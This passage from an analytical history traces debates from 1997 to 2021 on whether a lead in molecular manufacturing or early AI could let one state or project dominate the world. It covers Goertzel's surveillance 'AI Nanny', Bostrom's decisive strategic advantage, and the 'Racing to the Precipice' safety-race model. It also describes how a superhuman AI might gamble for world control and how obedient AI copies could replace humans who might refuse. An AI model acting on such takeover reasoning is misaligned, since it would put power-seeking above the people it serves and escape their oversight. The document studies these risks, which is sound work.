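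His appeal to democratic reluctance covers only democracies, and the early nuclear record supports it only weakly. Gubrud accepted that a nation with a sufficient lead could disarm all its rivals, perhaps with few casualties. He found such a lead implausible but thought fear of one would be the strongest reason for an arms race. He wanted states to agree to ban weapons in space and to monitor each other to show that nobody was preparing for mass production, and eventually to build a single international security system.

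Forecasts of which country would lead now look wrong. The Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of a 1991 book that Drexler wrote with Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, describes a scenario in which Japan leads, Europe follows with some hostility, and the United States trails. Strategists in all three play war games with the technology and come away shaken. China is not among the three, and six years later Gubrud put it in the second rank.

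### One-sided possession and international control

Chris Phoenix and Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small American think tank, in 2002. They took the military danger at least as seriously as Gubrud had. Treder argued that nuclear deterrence and trade had kept the great powers from a third world war, and that molecular manufacturing would weaken both. Countries that could make everything they needed from local materials would have less reason to stay on good terms with one another. The new weapons would also not produce a stable balance like the nuclear one, because a country could make vast numbers of a new weapon overnight, without the large industrial effort that lets outsiders track a nuclear programme. Uncertainty about a neighbour's strength might make a government cautious, but might also tempt it to attack before the neighbour had armed.

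Self-sufficiency would affect what a state wants as well as what it can do. A government that depends on foreign markets loses a lot by dominating its customers, and self-sufficiency would reduce that loss. But self-sufficiency would also remove one reason for conquest, since a country that can make what it needs at home has less use for other countries' factories and oil. Gubrud thought the competition would shift to newly usable territory in the oceans and in space.

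In *Nano-Guns, Nano-Germs, and Nano-Steel* (2006), Treder considered a war in which only one side has molecular manufacturing. He compared it with Francisco Pizarro's victory in 1532, when 169 Spaniards defeated an Inca army of 80,000 in a day. Treder believed that no country without the technology could resist one that had it, however small the attacker, and that the war might leave the victor "in total command of the world".

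The comparison is weaker than it looks. Pizarro's victory did not settle the conquest, since the Spaniards took the last Inca stronghold only in 1572. The Incas also had no means of harming Spain, whereas several countries today could destroy an attacker's cities. Treder does not discuss how molecular weapons would deal with that threat. Gubrud had described some possible steps against a nuclear arsenal, including deep shelters for whole populations, interceptors in almost unlimited numbers, and insect-sized saboteurs that would disable missiles before a war began.

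One of Treder's aims for responsible nanotechnology was to prevent a monopoly by any one nation, bloc or corporation. To that end, *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) proposed that people everywhere use a standard, self-contained "nanofactory" under central control. As Vandermolen describes the plan, a closely guarded crash programme would develop the nanofactory first, then give copies to countries around the world, beginning with the poorest. Built-in limits would stop the machines from making weapons or free-roaming replicators, and any machine that was tampered with would destroy itself. Governments that could get the benefits free would have less reason to start their own programmes.

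However, the plan works only if someone finishes first and keeps control. Until the nanofactories are distributed, and perhaps afterwards, whoever runs the programme holds the monopoly that the plan is supposed to prevent. Phoenix and Treder recognised the dangers of central control in *Small Machines, Big Choices*, which lists oppressive world government among the possible results of molecular manufacturing, alongside a fast arms race that leads to global war. Their chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, describes the technology's risks as global in scope and highly probable.

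Thomas Vandermolen, a US Navy intelligence officer, wrote in a US Air Force journal that a state with molecular manufacturing could build up its forces within weeks or months and easily overwhelm an enemy without it. He advised against the United States developing the technology alone and imposing rules on everyone else. He thought that because the relevant science was international, a purely American programme might fall behind one that drew on researchers from many countries, and that being the only power with the technology would badly damage the country's reputation. He preferred an international organisation in which the United States would play a major part.

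Vandermolen's article shows that an officer could see the opportunity and recommend against taking it, though one article is poor evidence of what a government would do. His reasons were also practical, and the first would not have applied if an American programme had been clearly ahead. He rejected a ban because nearly everyone would want the technology's civilian benefits, and because making weapons with it would require no exotic material that inspectors could detect at a distance. He admitted that the organisation he favoured would be supremely difficult to establish.

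### Whether anyone can build it

All of this depends on molecular manufacturing being possible. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers could not work. To control a chemical reaction, he wrote, a machine would have to control every atom around the reaction site. That would take many "fingers", and fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because the atoms they carried would bond to them and not come off.

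Drexler answered that assemblers would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, much as enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that make proteins) do, rather than pick up single atoms with fingers. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003, Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, and that chemistry in water cannot make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said that his machines would need neither enzymes nor water because they would position molecules mechanically. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together would rarely produce the intended reaction.

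Vandermolen judged Smalley's arguments inconclusive and thought Smalley and Drexler often argued past each other. He replied that nature already does a form of molecular manufacturing when it turns soil, water and sunlight into timber. This is a good answer to the claim that self-copying molecular machinery is impossible, but it does not show that a factory could make missiles on command. The military argument requires a machine that is both fast and versatile. Some bacteria double in about twenty minutes, but they make more bacteria, from a narrow range of materials.

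The US National Research Council reviewed the question in 2006. Its committee accepted that theorists could make calculations about such systems, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict their speed, error rates, efficiency or range of chemical reactions. The doubling example depends on these quantities. If a molecular factory took a year to copy itself instead of a day, a ten-day lead would give the leader only about two percent more capacity.

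Predictions of early arrival have not come true. According to KurzweilAI's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), Phoenix said that there was very little doubt the technology would arrive within three decades, and that it might take only ten years. Eleven years later, in notes of a conversation with GiveWell (2014), a charity evaluator, he still treated catastrophic dangers as a longer-term concern that would come with mature nanofactories. A review the following year, GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), found only a few small non-profit organisations working directly on the subject and little explicit attention from universities. ("Atomically precise manufacturing" is the more recent name for molecular manufacturing.)

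Umbrello and Baum (2018) later weighed nanotechnology's harms against its benefits in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, covering wealth, the environment, military affairs, surveillance, AI and space travel. In military affairs, they counted a better chance of nuclear disarmament as a benefit and violence by rogue actors as a harm. They leaned towards a net benefit but drew no firm conclusion, because nobody had measured the effects well. The disarmament they counted as a benefit is close to what worried Gubrud. New weapons that made nuclear arsenals less important might let states give those arsenals up, but they might also remove the main deterrent to attack.

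By 2026 nobody had publicly demonstrated a machine that could build a wide range of products atom by atom. Researchers can place individual atoms. Scientists at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms in 1989, and in 2025 the Australian firm Silicon Quantum Computing reported a small quantum processor made from phosphorus atoms positioned in silicon. The instruments used for this work are large, slow, and made in ordinary factories. Vandermolen noted that a single molecular fabricator would need thousands of years to make an object big enough to see. The military argument depends on fabricators that build more fabricators, which nobody had publicly demonstrated either.

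### From nanotechnology to AI

Attention moved to AI partly because AI advanced quickly while molecular manufacturing did not. But some people had changed their priorities before either had made much progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued on a mailing list that superhuman AI should come first. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive it and then superhuman AI as well, whereas a friendly superhuman AI could help to manage nanotechnology. When another participant objected to giving a superior mind all the weapons, Yudkowsky answered that this was better than giving them to a human, since "We *know* what humans do with weapons." In another message he wrote that he could see no way of developing nanotechnology that did not end in a short war.

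He later became one of the best-known advocates of halting work on superhuman AI. His 2001 comparison also left out the possibility that a government might use AI as a powerful tool for some years, in which case AI would also bring the danger he saw in nanotechnology. Gubrud had noticed this in 1997, in a paper that many credit with the first use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence". He pointed out that people, more than materials, limit how fast a country can design and produce weapons, because people tire, make mistakes and sometimes resist. Machines that could replace human judgement in mines, factories and planning offices would create a military economy that could expand itself, though more slowly than molecular factories would. A government could order it into action "without delay or resistance".

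AI could also produce molecular manufacturing, as Goertzel expected. In a 1981 paper, Drexler proposed designing new proteins as a first step towards molecular machines, when nobody could yet do this reliably. Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing proteins with computers, and half to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for an AI system that predicts protein structures. Software has thus removed much of the first obstacle on Drexler's route. But proteins are soft and mostly work in water. Getting from them to stiff machines that can build almost anything would probably take several generations of tools, and researchers would have to make and test each one before using it to build the next.

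Early general AI might greatly shorten the design work but shorten the laboratory work much less. If the laboratory work took years, a state with a nine-month lead in AI would lose that lead before it had a molecular factory. If good simulations made most of the experiments unnecessary, the state might build the factory first, and even a lead of days could then be a very large advantage.

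## The interval before superhuman AI, 2001–2012

A state with a short lead in AI can use it against rivals only while people can still direct it. Around 2000, the few people who discussed how long that period might last did so mostly on Extropians and SL4, two mailing lists for technology enthusiasts. They usually asked what a superhuman machine would do to humanity, but some worried at least as much about the people who would give it orders.

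In August 1999 Jeff Davis wrote on the Extropians list that even the best government would be "a poor master for a superior intelligence", and that the military and intelligence culture fell far short of the best. Bradbury (1999), in *Re: IA vs. AI (vs. humanity)*, replied that open-source software offered a way out. He thought that a project he called AI@home, if it got going, would probably bypass anything the military or the government tried. Publishing a system stops one state from having it alone, which narrows that state's advantage, but a state with far more computers than anyone else could still run far more copies.

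Goertzel raised a similar worry on SL4 in October 2000, in a message that Atkins (2000) passed on in *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*. He feared "evil humans using AI in evil ways", but had no great fear that AI would turn evil for reasons of its own. He expected AI systems on the internet to develop by being useful to their human masters rather than by fighting other creatures, and could only speculate about what they would be like once they stopped being mainly servants.

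In *Thoughts on AI Morality* (2002), Goertzel wrote that the period of service might end in a "hard takeoff", in which an AI of roughly human ability rewrites its own code to become more intelligent, and each improvement helps it make the next. He admitted that nobody could estimate how fast the growth would be, and that unforeseen limits might stop it. His main concern was how to give an AI values that would survive repeated rewriting.

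Ten years later, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) stated the danger before takeoff more clearly in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. They reported the argument that moderately advanced AI in the hands of immoral people may be riskier than highly advanced AI going wrong by itself. They also described how outsiders might get hold of such a system from a closed project run by a trusted elite. Someone could subvert the project's leaders, a member could defect for money or power, or an outside party could use force.

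### How long the interval might last

Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity*, first written in 1996, implies a transition period of about four years. In a passage quoted by Goertzel (2015) in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, the essay assumes that computers double in speed with every two years of research. Once AIs that think at human speed take over the research, the first doubling takes two years. The AIs then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, for a total of four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …). The AIs still think at about human speed for the first two years, so a government would have some time to deal with machines it could keep up with. Yudkowsky later repudiated parts of the essay.

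The four-year figure assumes that progress depends on faster computers, which someone has to design and build. But Yudkowsky also pointed out that an AI could reprogram itself directly. If each change to the software took minutes to write and test, and each made the next one easier, the whole series could take an afternoon. Goertzel reported that by 2004 Yudkowsky thought AI would most likely go from near-human to superhuman intelligence within hours or minutes.

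Others expected a longer interval. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029 and a general technological transformation, the "Singularity", 16 years later, in 2045. Goertzel expected a much shorter gap, and he read Bostrom as expecting years rather than decades. Goertzel and Pitt called comparisons between self-improving AI and a nuclear chain reaction "more poetic than scientific", because nobody had experimented with such a process and it might meet unknown bottlenecks.

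In a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), its co-founder Holden Karnofsky gave Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, a reason to doubt a sudden takeoff. He expected that in any field, including the study of intelligence, a team of people and computers would surpass people before a computer did so alone. If he was right, the most capable researchers would for some time be people working with machines. A government can hire such people, give them orders, or put guards around their building. A gradual takeoff would therefore lengthen the transition period and also leave a state with research teams it knows how to seize.

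### Whether a government would have time

A government that wants to benefit from seizing early general AI has to notice that the system exists, decide what to do, take control of it, and use it against rivals. Suppose these steps take N, D, C and U, and the transition period before superhuman AI lasts T. The government can seize the system in that period only if T is longer than N + D + C, and can finish using it only if T is longer than N + D + C + U.

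The American response to the first Soviet atomic bomb shows how long these steps can take even when a government treats the matter as urgent. The Soviet Union tested the bomb on 29 August 1949. An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris on 3 September, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. He did not order work on a hydrogen bomb to proceed until the end of January 1950, and the United States first tested a full-scale thermonuclear device in November 1952. A government can take legal control much more quickly. Truman seized most of the American steel industry with a single order in April 1952, although the Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later.

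Suppose a prepared government already has officials inside the laboratory and needs two weeks to notice, decide and take control, then three months for a campaign against rival computer networks. An unprepared government needs a year to reach the same point and two more years to turn the system's designs into weapons. These figures are only illustrative, but they show which takeoff speeds matter.

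| Transition period | Prepared government | Unprepared government |
|---|---|---|
| A few hours | Cannot seize the system | Cannot seize the system |
| One month | Gains control but cannot finish its campaign | Cannot seize the system |
| Six months | Gains control and finishes its campaign | Cannot seize the system |
| Two years | Gains control and finishes its campaign | Gains control but cannot finish its weapons |
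| Four years | Gains control and finishes its campaign | Gains control and finishes its weapons |

On Yudkowsky's later view, no government could react to a takeoff in time. But a government that expected a takeoff to last only a few hours would want its own people in control when it began, so it would have to take over the laboratory while the AI was still below human level. A belief in fast takeoff could therefore lead a government to seize the AI earlier than it otherwise would.

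Acting in advance requires a warning, and people on the mailing lists disagreed about whether there would be one. In October 2000 Hal, in *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, predicted that intelligent machines would cause practical and ethical trouble long before any of them became superhuman, so society would see the danger coming and might set up "Turing Police" to restrict research. Atkins, who directed the Singularity Institute, asked in reply whether the government would watch every line of code that every hacker typed. His objection is weaker if the most capable systems need enormous data centres, which are much easier to find than a programmer. Even so, the warning may be hard to interpret. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, expected gradual, messy improvements that would blur the line between narrow AI, which does particular tasks, and general AI. Officials might watch the whole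 process without seeing a point at which they needed to make a decision.

A state's lead may also end before the transition period does. If the transition lasts four years and the nearest rival is nine months behind, the leader has the technology to itself for only nine months. That is long enough for the prepared government in the table but too short for the unprepared one. A longer transition therefore mainly gives more governments time to obtain early general AI and consider using it, and does little to extend the leader's opportunity.

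### The steward and the AI Nanny

In a 2004 essay, Goertzel asked how humanity could survive technologies that might let one person destroy all life. He doubted that people would give up advanced technology or become less violent. He thought technical safeguards would work only if a limited class of people kept the most advanced technology and used it to monitor everyone else. This led him to the idea of the AI steward, which he also called "AI Big Brother".

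The steward would not try to improve itself, and it could depend on people for its survival. It would search surveillance data for anyone plotting against the established order or working towards dangerous technology. With the help of human scientists, it might learn to scan brains around the world for thoughts about molecular assemblers, self-modifying AI or any mind that could compete with its own. In extreme cases it might alter the brains of rebellious researchers. It would allow a move towards superhuman AI only if it and the vast majority of people agreed.

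Goertzel disliked this future and preferred a self-improving AI that valued joy, growth and choice. But he thought the steward might be the best option if experiments with simpler systems showed that self-improving AI was too dangerous. He conceded that a power bloc would probably build the steward, and hoped that a reform of world politics or a small group with good intentions could bring about a good outcome. Such a group might work inside the United Nations or a national government.

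The concession is more damaging than he admitted. To stop dangerous research everywhere, the steward would have to find hidden laboratories in every country, work out what they were doing, and overcome any government that protected them, including governments with nuclear weapons. It would also have to prevent anyone from building a rival machine. A state that wanted to dominate the world would need a machine with the same abilities. The steward differs from that machine only in its goals and in who can change them, and a foreign government could not easily check either. A rival state that learned of the project would have as much reason to fear it as the Soviet Union would have had to fear Drexler's shields.

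In his message of 2000, Goertzel considered a global authority that would allow only compassionate AI programs onto the internet. He called it "benevolent fascism" and said it would never work because nobody owned the net. By 2011 he thought something similar might be the best path. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) described a machine as far above people as people are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a vast force of robots. The machine would help to abolish disease and scarcity, block technologies that threatened its work, and avoid any action that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance. Within 200 years it would hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI.

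His case for building an AI nanny was that nobody could halt technology, that small groups would be able to do ever more damage, and that human institutions would be less and less able to stop them. He also thought a nanny would be much easier to build than a reliably good superhuman AI. He did not want to restrict technology forever, but his 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, allowed for a nanny that would prevent superhuman AI permanently as well as one that would only delay it.

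When critics said that an AI nanny would require a world government, Goertzel more or less agreed. He thought that either the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they ever had, or one party would have to install the machine "without asking everybody else's permission", and he found both conceivable. The second route is the domination that people feared, and the machine's limited mandate would be the only protection against it.

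Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the Singularity Institute, objected that making a nanny AI safe would mean solving most or all of the problems of making a superhuman AI safe, according to *Nanny AI*, a reference entry on the LessWrong forum. If they are right, the nanny will not be ready until people hardly need it. Goertzel thought it much easier to keep an AI's goals fixed if the AI did not radically rewrite itself. If he is right, a government could use the same methods to build an equally reliable machine with worse goals.

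Alexey Turchin tried to make Goertzel's AI nanny more practical. *First human upload as AI Nanny* objects that the nanny would still be superintelligent and hard to control, and proposes using a computer copy of a human mind instead, since it would differ less from people. Around 2018 Turchin also proposed a version that needed only narrow AI. In this version, the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, most probably the American National Security Agency or its Chinese counterpart, would combine surveillance, codebreaking and military planning to gain a decisive strategic advantage, then use it to police AI research everywhere.

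Turchin chose an intelligence service because a state cannot know it has a decisive lead until it knows what its rivals have. He expected the lead to last perhaps no more than a year, and warned that a smaller lead would make a takeover riskier and possibly more violent. He called the plan dangerous but realistic. In his plan a power bloc builds the safeguard from the start, whereas Goertzel had feared that a power bloc would capture it. Turchin's plan also does not require early general AI, so a state could attempt it before the transition period began. The state would still have to subdue another nuclear power, and Turchin offered only hypothetical ways to do that.

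### A long transition or a short one

If a state is most likely to misuse AI during the transition period, a short transition looks safer. Yudkowsky's early preference for reaching friendly superhuman AI before nanotechnology rested on a similar distrust of people, but it assumed that someone could make the AI friendly in time. According to Goertzel, Yudkowsky became increasingly impressed by how hard it would be to specify human values and to make an AI keep them as it grew. Unless those problems were solved, a fast takeoff would replace the risk of people misusing AI with an AI that no one could control.

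People who fear superhuman AI more than governments have good reason to want a long transition, because empires fall and a conquered country may recover, whereas extinction is permanent. Extra years would also let researchers test their methods on systems they could still switch off. Goertzel and Pitt recommended slowing the early stages of self-improvement by building AI that would want to consult people and other AIs about changes to itself. They also wanted work on general AI to start soon, before computing became so powerful that people with little interest in ethics could build it by brute force.

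The best argument against a slowdown is that it would affect the most careful developers first. A June 2002 message, *Re: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*, argued that it would hold back universities and non-profit groups before companies, companies before the military, and liberal democracies before rogue states. *RE: Fluffy bunnies and the FAI*, from the same month, quotes a similar claim that competition between states would lead well-funded military laboratories to build superhuman machines unless the world united politically. Goertzel thought China and Russia would most likely see an opportunity if the United States stopped work on AI.

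This is a strong argument against one country slowing down alone, but a weaker one against a slowdown that also covers military laboratories. Goertzel and Pitt doubted that governments could achieve the broader kind. They expected that an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that convinced the public and policymakers that human-level AI was close, would set off rapid development while diplomats were still negotiating. States could also hide AI research more easily than nuclear tests, and nobody had a clear rule for telling narrow AI from the beginnings of general AI.

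Whether it is better to wait a year for superhuman AI depends on three probabilities. Let r be the chance that superhuman AI ends in disaster if it arrives now, s the lower chance if it arrives a year later, and h the chance that a state uses AI to dominate the world during that extra year. If both outcomes are equally bad, waiting improves the odds when (1 − h)(1 − s) > 1 − r, or equivalently when h < (r − s)/(1 − s). If a year of safety research would cut the risk of disaster from 30 to 25 percent, waiting is worthwhile as long as h is below about 7 percent. If it would cut the risk only from 10 to 9 percent, the limit falls to about 1 percent. Someone who considers domination half as bad as losing control of AI could accept roughly twice as high a value of h in each case.

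If researchers make the easiest improvements first, the first years of delay may be worth much more than later ones. But nobody in these debates had a reliable estimate of any of the three numbers, and the numbers affect one another. If rival states spend the extra year racing each other and cutting safety work, s may be no lower than r, in which case the delay adds political risk without making superhuman AI safer.

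## How large a lead would be decisive, 2009–2019

A delay does little good if rival states race each other in the meantime, and how hard they race depends on how much they expect to gain from a lead. Between 2009 and 2019, a few researchers, several of them at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to work out how large that gain would be.

Carl Shulman took up the subject in a 2009 conference paper, *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions*. An intelligence explosion is the runaway self-improvement that Goertzel called a hard takeoff, and the prospect of one affects arms control in two opposite ways. If the winner might take everything, a state has more reason to race, and to cheat on a treaty, than it had with nuclear weapons. Rivals could eventually match the advantage a country gained by hiding ten atomic bombs from inspectors, but they might never again be the equals of a country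 that hid one laboratory until its AI became superhuman. However, a working treaty also becomes more valuable, because a hurried project that goes wrong could harm everyone. The temptation to cheat depends partly on how long the cheating would need to stay hidden, and therefore on how a lead in time turns into a lead in power.

### The gap between projects

In the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and whether it would use that advantage to form a "singleton", a single decision-making body strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. Katja Grace summarised the chapter for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7* (2014). Bostrom's answer depends mainly on how the gap between the leading project and the next one compares with the length of the takeoff.

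In the past technology races he examined, the leader was usually between a few months and a few years ahead. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the first American satellite followed Sputnik by four months. A project with a lead of this size would finish a week-long takeoff before its nearest rival began, but the same lead would be short compared with a thirty-year takeoff, and several projects would go through it at the same time.

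Bostrom pointed out that the leader might end up far ahead even if the second project began its takeoff before the first had finished, because growth may accelerate. Suppose a takeoff lasts twelve months and an AI's capability after *t* months is 12/(12 − *t*), so that it starts at 1 and rises ever more steeply. A second project follows the same path one month behind. After six months the leader is at 2 and the follower at about 1.7. After eleven months they are at 12 and 6, and three days before the end of the leader's takeoff they are at 120 and about 11. The gap widens because capability grows far more in a month near the end than in a month near the start. In Treder's nanotechnology example, the ratio between the two sides stayed fixed because the doubling time was constant.

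The curve is only an illustration, and no real system could follow it to the end. Once the leader's growth slowed, the follower would start to catch up. Bostrom's historical cases are also mostly large state programmes to build bombs and rockets, which a rival can't copy the way it could copy software. A reader of Grace's summary asked why a rival with access to the leader's code could not run it at once. Another answered that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might not suit its computers. These obstacles would delay a rival by weeks or months, which would matter only in a fast takeoff.

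### Whether a government would take over

Bostrom distinguished between the people who work on a project and those who control it. A small team might build the first superhuman AI, especially if most of the necessary ideas had already been published, while a government decided what the team did with it. He thought large powers that saw an intelligence explosion coming might monitor the researchers or take control of their work. Large projects would be easy to watch, but a small one that had been secret from the start would be hard to find.

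Governments might also fail to see what was happening. Bostrom suggested that companies and academics might resist the idea that their research was dangerous, and that officials might believe them. One reader of the chapter concluded that a government could more easily nationalise the most successful projects than ban all of them, because successful projects have large budgets, employ well-known experts and send people to conferences. If so, the easier policy would also turn a commercial race into a race between states.

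Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed a dissenting note to Grace's summary, thought states were more likely to use force against companies than the reverse. If a firm became economically dominant through AI, he expected governments to confiscate its assets long before it could seize other people's.

### Why an AI might use a lead that a government would not

The United States did not use the advantage its nuclear monopoly gave it, partly because its planners doubted that they could win a war. Grace pointed out that the country was already a large part of the world, and that a small group with the same weapon would have found it far harder to dominate everyone else.

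Bostrom nevertheless thought that a superhuman AI with a decisive advantage would be more likely than a human group to use it. One of his reasons was that humans are averse to risk. A government offered a gamble with even odds of ruling the world or being destroyed would almost certainly decline, because its members already have a great deal to lose and would not value world rule enough to compensate. An AI, however, might value every extra unit of resources equally. If such an AI held a tenth of the world's resources, it would accept, because the gamble would multiply its expected holdings by five. If it already held half, the gamble would gain it nothing on average.

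Human groups and AIs may also differ in loyalty. A human group that wants to dominate the world needs soldiers, engineers and officials to carry out its plan, and any of them may refuse, talk to a journalist, or worry about being pushed aside afterwards. Copies of a single AI with the same goals might not have this problem.

During the transition period, people would still choose whether to gamble, so human caution would still apply. But the state would need fewer people to carry out the decision, because obedient AI systems would replace many of those who could have refused.

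### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

Even a state that never uses AI against anyone may cut corners on safety because it fears what a rival would do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this effect mathematically.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team does not care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success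 would be as bad as a disaster.

The model captures fear of domination through its enmity parameter, *e*. This is low for a government that expects a victorious rival to go on trading with it, and close to 1 for a government that expects to be conquered. The paper leaves aside values above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. They consider three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's.

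If two teams with µ = 2 and *e* = 1 know nothing, both choose total safety, so there is no risk of disaster. A team that lowered its safety to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning from 50 to about 55 percent, but one in ten of its victories would be a disaster, so its chance of a safe victory would fall to about 49 percent.

If each team knows its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/2. A team with a capability of 0.5 knows it is probably behind and would have no chance with full precautions, so it lowers its safety to 0.25. A team with a capability of 1.5 can set its safety higher, at 0.75. The more capable team always wins. Its capability is 4/3 on average, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is one third.

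If both teams' capabilities are public, only the gap between them matters. Suppose the capabilities are 1.5 and 1.3. The weaker team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, so it has nothing to lose by dropping all its precautions, which would give it a score of 1.3. To stay ahead, the leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.2, which makes the risk of disaster 80 percent. Without knowing its rival's capability, the same leader would have accepted a risk of only 25 percent. If the weaker team's capability were 0.3, the leader could take full precautions. Knowing a rival's capability therefore makes a lopsided race safer and a close race much more dangerous. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the risk is about 42 percent.

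The paper's formulas give the following risks of disaster when µ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The pattern has exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and µ is high, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and the best of many teams is rarely weak. When µ and enmity are both low, the race can be safer if teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. A higher µ reduces the risk in every case, because teams gain less by skipping precautions.

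Spying can add to the danger by revealing how close a race is. A state that spies on a rival laboratory may discover that it is comfortably ahead, or that it is nearly level and must hurry. The CIA's mistake about the date of the first Soviet bomb may have been calming for that reason. But secrecy also makes agreements harder, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, because states that can't see each other's work have little reason to trust each other's promises.

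In the model, a state's team can respond to a rival only by lowering its own precautions. It can't steal the rival's work, bomb its computers or negotiate. *AI race*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that a race between governments rather than firms could make war between great powers more likely.

Armstrong and colleagues recommended reducing enmity by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded in the 1980s to prepare for nanotechnology, held a meeting in 2018 on general AI and the great powers. The meeting's report also favoured coordination among companies and governments over trying to win the race. Neither the model nor the meeting showed how a government could reduce the enmity of a rival that expected to be dominated.

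### Whether a slow takeoff could still produce a winner

Bostrom's argument is strongest if takeoff is fast. In his note to Grace's summary, Christiano argued that new technologies normally spread. A small group with a better technology still does less research than the rest of the world combined, and it usually sells that technology because it is worth more when more people use it. In wartime, rivals form coalitions and share technology until at most a handful of camps remain. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

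The same reasoning is much less reassuring when applied to states. A country that produces a quarter of the world's output would only need to triple its output to match all other countries combined, if theirs stayed the same.

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a researcher at OpenAI, argued that even a slow takeoff might allow one project to take over the world. He thought that since the Industrial Revolution, a country thirty years ahead of all others in technology could probably have conquered them. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months might be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common among technology companies. He also expected AI companies to keep their secrets better than industrialising countries had, because spies would have only a few years to steal from a single company, while earlier spies had decades to steal from a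 whole economy.

Kokotajlo withdrew the core of this argument in early 2021, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a project has 300 ideas that nobody else has, and its rivals discover 100 a year, so it is three years ahead. If AI then lets everyone discover 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas give it a lead of less than four months. To remain three years ahead, the project would need 3,000 ideas that its rivals lack.

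A project that produced all its own ideas could build up a large store of private discoveries, because its discoveries would speed up along with everyone else's. Kokotajlo compared two such projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they remain three seconds apart. If most of a project's progress comes from research that anyone can use, however, the gap in time shrinks. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much of the leader's progress depends on work it keeps to itself.

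A government can change that proportion in ways a company can't. It can classify research across a whole country, ban exports, and tax the growing economy to fund a secret project that earns nothing. In response to Kokotajlo's argument, Christiano accepted that it "wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" and eventually win a war easily, but he still doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company might instead gain control of its own government through lobbying, activism, and perhaps some "skullduggery".

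Rivals can also join forces against a leader. But a coalition of several countries has many more employees and networks to protect than a single laboratory, so the leader may learn more from the coalition than the reverse. The outsiders also may not all unite. In the discussion of Grace's summary, readers pointed out that the Spanish conquerors of Mexico and Peru had many local allies who hoped to benefit from the fall of the existing empires. A state with a lead in AI could offer access to its AI in return for support.

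The historical premise is doubtful as well. Britain led the Industrial Revolution and acquired the largest empire in history, but it never subdued France, Germany or the United States, and it had lost its industrial lead by 1900. The United States was far more than thirty years ahead of the Taliban in weapons, yet the Taliban were governing Afghanistan again twenty years after the American invasion. A large lead helps a state win battles and destroy equipment, but governing a hostile population requires other things, including people willing to stay there. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* therefore treats the claim that AI could give a modern superpower a decisive advantage as needing its own argument, separate from the claim that AI will be powerful.

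### How investment changes attack and defence

The value of a given lead may depend on how much both sides have invested. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses simple models of ground invasion and cyberattack in which the attacker and defender both increase their investment. In these models, the increases help the attacker at first and the defender later.

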